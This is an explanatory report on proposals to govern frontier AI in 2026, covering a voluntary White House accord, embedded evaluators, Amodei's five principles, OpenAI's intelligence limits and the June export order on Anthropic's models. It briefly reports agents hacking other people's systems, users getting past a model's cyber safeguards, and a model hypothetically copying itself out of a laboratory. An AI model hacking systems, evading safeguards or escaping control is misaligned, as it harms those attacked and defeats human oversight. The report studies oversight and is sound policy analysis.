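Each company promised internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training as well as deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and keep models from hacking other people's systems, which OpenAI's agents had done that summer. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work. Both report to an independent committee of the board, which makes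 sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord covers training, so it applies earlier than the EU's product rules do. But its reports go only to the board, and the companies don't have to report to the state. The accord has no regulator and no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to write the standards themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

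An independent board committee could still matter because directors can overrule a chief executive, but how much depends on who can replace the directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so a committee there would struggle to resist him. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the computing power that developers rent, are not among the signatories.

The accord could gain legal force through California's SB 53. If a company copied the four layers into the safety policy it publishes under that law, the state's attorney general could enforce them, at least until the company changed the policy. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

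### Evaluators with a desk in the office

The clearest step of the kind the accord describes came from a promise Anthropic had already made. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI soon made the same commitment.

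Six researchers from METR have had this access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

A company could leave this kind of fact out of its confidential summaries under SB 53. The fact also matters for Cotra's argument about runaway leads. If research runs at double speed, a three-month lead is worth about six months of progress at the old pace. A doubling is far less than the tenfold speed-up in the earlier illustration, but it means that the feedback has begun.

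The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are doing useful things but have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, because they have intellectual property to protect and because openness is expensive and annoying. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer and compares the arrangement to bank supervision. But a bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR's researchers currently work at the laboratories' invitation. They can publish problems they find, within whatever terms they have agreed, but they can't stop anything.

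### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published the second essay on 30 November 2026. He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He does think that the industry should slow down, and he offers "an early outline" of a federal law to make it do so. The fullest account of the details is in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The law would apply only to frontier companies and rest on five principles:

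1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release. It would also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that hold a government licence, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
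3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing.** An expert agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond one of them unless its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

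The power to block is the largest change from existing law. Under Amodei's principles, the company in the earlier example, which never released its 2028 model, would have to assess the risks before training it, and an official could forbid the training run.

Anthropic proposed a regulatory framework in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test means the framework could cover a rich laboratory with no revenue, which SB 53 does not.

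Amodei gives no values for the capability thresholds and does not say how much risk is "unacceptable", so two regulators could apply the same law very differently. thezvi doubts that risk reports alone would restrain anyone. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy, and he expects that a less willing company could satisfy almost any reporting rule on paper.

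Amodei asks for a law because, he writes, "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and one company that ignored the rules could endanger everybody. Events in the weeks before his essay partly support him. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

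Anthropic used the delay to fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will last longer if progress by January is poor. He presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them whenever it chose.

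### How a waiting period would work

Amodei distinguishes between AI that helps human researchers, which every frontier developer already uses, and full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks today's models can't build their successors on their own but may be able to soon. The waiting period is meant to keep people involved between one generation of models and the next.

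Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March that is much more capable than any before it. Under a 90-day rule, the company could not use it to improve the next model until 30 May. In the meantime, people would study how it behaves, and the company could use it for safety and security work. Its researchers could also keep designing the next model with the help of older ones. If the tests revealed something worrying, the agency could extend the wait. Otherwise, the company could start using the new model in that research on 30 May, and another 90-day wait would begin once the next model was trained.

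The effect of a wait depends on how fast research is already moving. If a company waits *W* days and then needs *T* more days to finish the next model, each generation takes *W* + *T* days. When *T* is six months, a short wait adds little. As AI takes over the research, *T* shrinks, and the wait becomes most of the cycle. Even if *T* fell to nearly zero, a company could complete at most 365 / *W* generations a year, provided that each model had to be built with the help of the one before.

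| Waiting period | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own trial) | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei as saying that the wait would act as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The calculation supports the comparison, since the rule would have little effect now and would restrain development most when it is fastest. But the rule limits only the number of generations, not the size of the improvement from one to the next, which is why Amodei also wants capability thresholds.

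Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days and starts when training ends. It covers models that exceed the best performance available, though Anthropic can still use such a model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period over time. The period stops Anthropic from immediately using a new model to develop its successor, but it gives researchers little time to find a subtle fault.

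A statute would have to close some gaps. A company could use a half-trained model for research before the waiting period began. It could split one large advance into several steps, each too small to trigger a wait. It could also describe work as safety research, often truthfully, when the same work made the next model more capable. An inspector who visited once a year would probably miss all of this, but an embedded evaluator might catch it, so the waiting period depends heavily on the third principle.

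### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic had meanwhile sent a few congressional offices a less ambitious proposal. After Amodei's first essay on pacing, the news site Politico reported that the company was quietly pitching its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, and the bill's text leaked.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced that summer. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft would require more disclosure than the FRONTIER Act but would have weaker enforcement and override more state law. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad".

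Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, was kinder. He called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable", which was more than other frontier laboratories had offered. It improved on the FRONTIER Act by keeping auditors in place continuously and giving them better access to information. He thought its two main weaknesses were that it gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and was much weaker on emergency shutdowns. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers, because they are the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse.

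Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a public statement, most of which appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said congressional offices had asked what the company's June framework would look like as a bill, and that the ideas in Amodei's pacing essay were too new to include. He promised to revise the section on state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure a laboratory can shut down a model.

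Cimino said the Commerce Department should be able to ask a federal court for an order blocking a model. The department would need to show that the model had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, and an independent evaluator's assessment would have to support the claim. A company that defied the order would be in contempt of court.

thezvi was not persuaded. A company that circulates a bill is stating its opening position, he argued, and lawmakers usually bargain down from there. The criticism is fair as far as negotiation goes. Anthropic had been asking since June for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, and in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* it had said that any override of state law should be "surgical". The November essay is closer to those positions than the draft was. In it Amodei says that a federal law should be a floor that states can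 build on, and that compliance with it should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. Anthropic has yet to put the essay into the form of a bill, and the draft gives some reason to wait for the wording.

### OpenAI's limits on intelligence

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a short statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that developers agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They would apply the limits even to well-behaved systems because, they write, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

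They would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the word that actually came next had probability *p*ᵢ at position *i*, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ ).

A model that gave each correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers can predict perplexity fairly well from the planned size of a training run, which makes it useful for deciding on the run in advance, whereas tests of dangerous abilities need a model that is at least partly trained.

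A model's score for predicting text is a poor measure of danger, however. The score changes with the choice of text, so developers would need a common test that none of them had trained on. Further training, better tools and more time to reason can make a system far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Altman and Brockman would use other evaluations alongside the score, and they want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

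Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman himself called it "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

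The statement is more useful for showing why voluntary restraint is hard. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and its leaders complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A shared rule would solve that problem, though competition law may limit what rivals can agree among themselves.

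### A brokers' regulator for AI, or a ban

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed filling the institutional gap with a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join FINRA and help pay for it. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A firm that loses before the SEC can appeal to a federal court.

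An AI body like this could hire people who understand the technology, pay them from industry fees, and update its standards faster than Congress can pass laws. It would also have a public supervisor, which the accord lacks. Expulsion ruins a stockbroker, who needs customers, but it would be a weaker threat to a developer that keeps its best model for internal use and so doesn't need permission to sell it. Congress would therefore have to make membership a condition of training a frontier model, or of buying or renting the chips.

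Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that goes further and would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

A ban takes the decision away from both companies and regulators, and no later official could waive it under pressure from a developer. But someone would still have to judge, before a system was built, whether it would be superintelligent. Trump complicated that judgment on the day of the accord by ordering the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. He also ordered it to propose a federal definition within 60 days. A definition that covered every chatbot would be useless for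 a ban, and a workable one would probably need the same capability tests that Amodei and OpenAI have yet to specify.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company and its board committee | Reports from an internal team and an outside auditor | No penalty |
| Amodei's five principles | A federal agency | Risk assessments, licensed tests, embedded evaluators | The agency could block release, training or internal use |
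| Anthropic's draft bill, as Cimino describes it | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | An independent evaluator's assessment | The court could block the model |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Left open | Perplexity, other tests and proof of monitorability | Left open |
| FINRA-style body | An industry body under a public supervisor | Its own examinations | Fines, suspension or expulsion, if it had FINRA's powers |
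| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, by a permanent ban | Whether a system counts as superintelligent | The company would break federal law |

### Would the companies write their own rules?

Under the accord, incumbent AI companies would openly write the rules. A FINRA-style body would give them a large say, and Anthropic has already drafted a bill. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that only firms with large legal teams can afford such rules, so incumbents will write them and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. David Sacks made the same complaint about the cost of the state laws, and it has the same weakness here.

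The complaint about authorship is harder to dismiss. Developers know things about their models that no agency knows, so any competent law will rely on their advice. But each company will prefer a test that its own models pass. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, for which it has published its own scores, and Anthropic proposes embedded evaluators, which it already has. These may be good ideas, but neither company is a neutral judge of them.

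Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column in Hot Air, claims that the AI safety organisations likely to supply evaluators share funders and long-standing personal ties with Anthropic. The field is small and many of its specialists have worked together, so lawmakers should take the concern seriously, and they have ordinary remedies for it. When its compulsory audits begin in 2028, Illinois will bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. Amodei's principles would also let a government agency run the tests itself, and a licensing system could require a company to rotate its evaluators or accept one it did not choose.

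### Who would check the regulator?

Le Pogam's other objection is stronger. He says Amodei spends pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. An agency that can stop a training run could also threaten to stop one in order to punish a company that criticised the government, favour a rival, or get access to a model on terms the developer had refused.

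Amodei's answer is to require officials to follow a defined procedure before they block anything. That helps, but how much depends on who reviews the result. Cimino's version offers a firmer check, because a president who wanted to hurt a developer would have to persuade both the judge making the decision and an evaluator who did not work for the government.

Requiring court approval would delay a halt. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, but they would be ruling on technical evidence that even specialists dispute, and a model copying itself out of a laboratory could escape before the hearing. As a compromise, an agency could order a halt on its own authority that would lapse after a short period, perhaps two weeks, unless a court extended it. Police powers to detain suspects work in much the same way. None of the proposals sets out such an arrangement, but it would address Bullock's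 worry about abuse while keeping the emergency power.

### Slower, with the same firms in front

A slowdown does not by itself spread power more widely. If every developer waits 90 days between model generations, the same company still leads and its executives still make the decisions. None of these proposals would bring a new firm to the frontier. Altman and Brockman say they want "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", but a limit on intelligence would not give other companies the chips or capital they need to compete.

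A waiting period leaves a follower as many months behind as before, but it slows progress, and on Cotra's reasoning a three-month lead is less likely to become insurmountable when progress is slower. The waiting period also gives evaluators, rivals and governments more time to notice what the leader is doing.

The choice of trigger could matter even more. Anthropic's trial applies to models that raise the highest level of performance available. If a law applied the same trigger across the industry, a company that only caught up with the leader would not have to wait. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days for the leader alone could use up most of its lead. If the trigger were instead based on improvement over the same company's previous model, every company would have to wait and their order would stay the same. The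 industry-wide trigger would keep several firms close together, which Cotra thought would be hard to engineer, but it would also prolong the tight race that worries her.

Foreign developers would not have to wait. Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind, rarely more, and some of his critics think that slowing American developers would let Chinese ones catch up. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants to combine domestic regulation with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and that he backs three bills to that end, the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. His plan for a legal power over training therefore relies on chip controls to slow the developers that the law would not cover.

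### What was law by early December 2026

At the start of December 2026, all of these were still promises, outlines or bills, and the accord remained voluntary. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were in force, and the New York and Illinois acts were due to take effect in January, but none of these laws lets an official forbid a training run. The Congress that convenes in January will have a Democratic majority, which may improve the chances of a federal law, as Punto Informatico notes, though President Trump could veto it.

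The federal government did have older powers written for other purposes, and it had already applied one of them, export control, to Anthropic's models in June.

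## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The law professor Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the US government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

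### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a gentler executive order. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. These provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a new model (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). But the order preserves the powers that agencies already hold under other laws, including export control.

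On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity could use it. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the government had helped to test Fable 5, and that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters officials had approved the launch.

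Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter. Anthropic had to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or giving it to any "foreign person", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so it included some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

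Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost every day. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
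|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | Selected cybersecurity partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Organisations on the government's list |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved partners |

Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the curbs. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) quotes from the letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

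### Two accounts of the danger

The government believed that users could get around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, had reported the weakness. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was and how the company had responded.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export order was a reluctant last resort. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation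 of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

On the night of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence and that the weakness was narrow. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on that basis. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time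 but also refuses harmless requests more often.

Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it had tested, so outsiders could repeat the comparison. The government published no evaluation that anyone could check. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, this is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. But Anthropic's published timeline does not mention Sacks's claim that the company had already turned down a request to act. If he is right, the order was less sudden than it looked.

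### How an export letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. Kessler's office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. The legal memorandum *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* had already listed these regulations among the most promising ways to oversee frontier models without new legislation.

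BIS normally controls an item by putting it on a public list. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have added model weights to the list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Lutnick's letter applied to all foreigners worldwide, whereas Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

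The order could apply to foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed export doctrine. Under this doctrine, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. For example, if Anthropic gave a copy of a model's weights to a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a visa, the law would treat that as an export to Canada, even though the file never left California.

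Ordinary customers, however, never receive the weights. They type questions and read the replies while the model stays on a server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a strong case that such access isn't an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover.

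The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to resemble a transfer. But ordinary software raises a similar problem, and the deemed-export rule still exempts the machine-readable version of a program, even though an engineer can, with effort, work backwards from it to the instructions a programmer wrote.

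Rozenshtein suggests a way around this. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might be an export. This could justify blocking certain answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered such use.

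The provisions Lutnick chose did not help his case. One concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, and it is hard to see how it covers a civilian user such as a dentist in Denmark. Another lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power that an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used before. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible software and technology, and that a frontier model is just the sort of dual-use capability they are meant to control. That is a good reason for Congress to bring remote access under export law, but it doesn't settle whether Congress has already done so.

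### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, notes that customers registered with an email address and did not have to state their citizenship. Location was a poor substitute because users can disguise it with commercial software, and blocking every foreign connection would not have stopped foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a Canadian in San Francisco.

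Business customers made the sorting harder still. Many had connected their own software to the models, so a single account might pass on requests from employees in several countries without Anthropic knowing who had typed them. In a briefing on Mondaq, a law firm warned companies that they might have to trace every internal tool that called Fable 5, and every foreign employee who could use it. Anthropic faced criminal penalties from the moment the letter arrived, so it had a strong reason to shut everyone out before sorting them.

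During the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect citizenship data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If Anthropic starts to check nationality, a future order could let American customers keep their access. Such an order would do less damage, but it would also be easier to issue because fewer American voters and businesses would notice.

### A request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day of the partial relief for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it had delayed the full public launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and would limit access to a small group of vetted partners. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable.

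OpenAI received a request rather than an export order, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that fell out with the Commerce Department. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that developers had now seen that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if they stay outside the scheme. After the Anthropic order, a developer that refused a voluntary review would be taking a considerable risk.

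### Governing by letter

The order to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI are examples of presidential regulation, in which the president and his appointees direct an industry through orders, letters and private requests instead of a statute written for the purpose. Critics mainly complain that outsiders can't see the rules. The public could read Lutnick's letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The administration also reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

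Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler testified that "is informed" letters don't need their formal approval and that this one had no interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy in private letters to single companies instead of writing rules that apply equally to everyone. One Republican also asked whether Congress should review the bureau's policies before giving it more enforcement money. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

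Some of the industry had also come to prefer written rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. A company can plan for a strict rule if it knows what the rule is, but Anthropic can do very little to plan around the condition that Lutnick can act again "should circumstances change."

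The argument for acting this way is speed. If a model on public sale could give a hostile intelligence service a new weapon, officials could not wait months for a regulation or years for Congress, and even a few days of hearings might be too long. The Commerce Department got the models offline in an evening. No other American authority described so far could have done that, and California, for instance, can only sue for a fine.

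But urgency justifies the first few days of an order better than the rest. By the second week, officials had had time to write down their reasons and show them to an independent reviewer. Under the two-week limit on emergency halts suggested earlier, the government would have had to persuade a judge by 26 June, which was also the day it began to relax the controls. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for judging the risks of frontier models and proportionate remedies. A requirement to fix the weakness within a few days might have been enough for Fable 5, although Sacks would say the administration had tried something close to that.

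The June order put Anthropic in an awkward position, because the company had been asking for a government power to block dangerous models. In its statement, Anthropic repeated that it wanted such a power, as part of a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That position is consistent, but the order gave the government the kind of power Anthropic had asked for without any of the safeguards, which shows how much depends on the wording of such a law.

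### What the company could appeal to

Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but he had not said what the company would have to prove to get one. An application would have gone to the department that had just issued the ban.

A lawsuit would have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution, and the doubts about whether access is an export would have given its case some support. It chose to negotiate instead. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get a company a faster and better result than litigation. That is probably sound advice for a company approaching a stock market flotation, as Anthropic was.

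One of Anthropic's customers did sue. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once the controls were lifted, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. So no court has ruled on whether the government may issue such an order, and Lutnick or a successor could send the same letter again. If every company that receives one settles within weeks, the limits of the power may never become clear.

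### Training could continue

Lutnick's order restricted who could receive the models. Anthropic's American employees could still use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside the company and train later models. The order shut out foreign employees for two weeks, and Rozenshtein points out that they might have included the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Export law can therefore affect training only indirectly. A developer that relies on foreign researchers, or on data centres abroad, would struggle to train a model if BIS required a licence for both. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control of this kind would make it very hard for American developers to recruit the foreign talent they depend on. But a company with an all-American team and American data centres could keep training models. The company in the earlier example, which trains a model in 2028 and never releases it, has no customers to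 cut off. Officials might not even know there was a model to name in the letter. They learned about the weakness in Fable 5 because Amazon's researchers could test the model.

The settlement went further than the order. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. This lets the government learn more about upcoming models, but it does not give officials the right to stop a training run. Lutnick could get these promises because Anthropic had a valuable product off the market, and a laboratory that sold nothing would not have been under the same pressure.

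### What rivals gained

Every other frontier developer kept selling its models while Anthropic's best models were off the market. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, but anyone who wanted the most capable system had to look elsewhere. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If Anthropic was right that several models could find the same flaws, the order moved business to its competitors without removing much of the danger.

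An 18-day interruption is too short to change how many companies can build frontier models, but a longer one might, because developers pay for chips and research with revenue from their newest models. The government could then influence which companies stay at the frontier by choosing whom to name in a letter. It could also favour some customers over others by choosing which "trusted" organisations get early access, and Thomas and colleagues report that this selection has been widely criticised as unfair and opaque. Foreign businesses also have a reason to look for suppliers outside the United States, since HSF Kramer now advises companies to plan for suddenly losing access to American models. Some of the alternatives are Chinese and may have weaker safeguards.

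It is harder to judge whether the administration singled out Anthropic for political reasons. Officials also asked OpenAI to slow its launch, which suggests that they were worried about hacking in general, and they lifted the order quickly once Anthropic had made changes. But they compelled Anthropic rather than just asking, unless Sacks is right that they had asked it too. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out by labelling it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A federal judge struck down that label in August as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

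## Government purchasing: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put two supply-chain-risk labels on Anthropic as a result of a dispute over contract terms, in which the Pentagon was a customer rather than a regulator. A federal judge struck down one label in August 2026, and an appeals court upheld the other in September.

A government can restrain a company through procurement (its purchases and the conditions it attaches to them) without passing a law to do so. It decides who is eligible to sell to it. For example, a Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the company could support classified projects. The contract then sets how the government may use the product, what the supplier may do with the government's data and, sometimes, what the government may audit. In a dispute, the government can cancel the contract, and it can also exclude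 the supplier from work that other companies do for the government.

Barring contractors from using a developer's product in military work does more damage than cancelling the developer's own contract, because so many companies sell to the Pentagon. These contractors may find it simpler to drop the product altogether. A large buyer's terms can also change what other customers get, since a developer that alters a model for that buyer may not want to pay for a second version. Anthropic, however, kept separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers.

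### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and treats most of these facts as undisputed.

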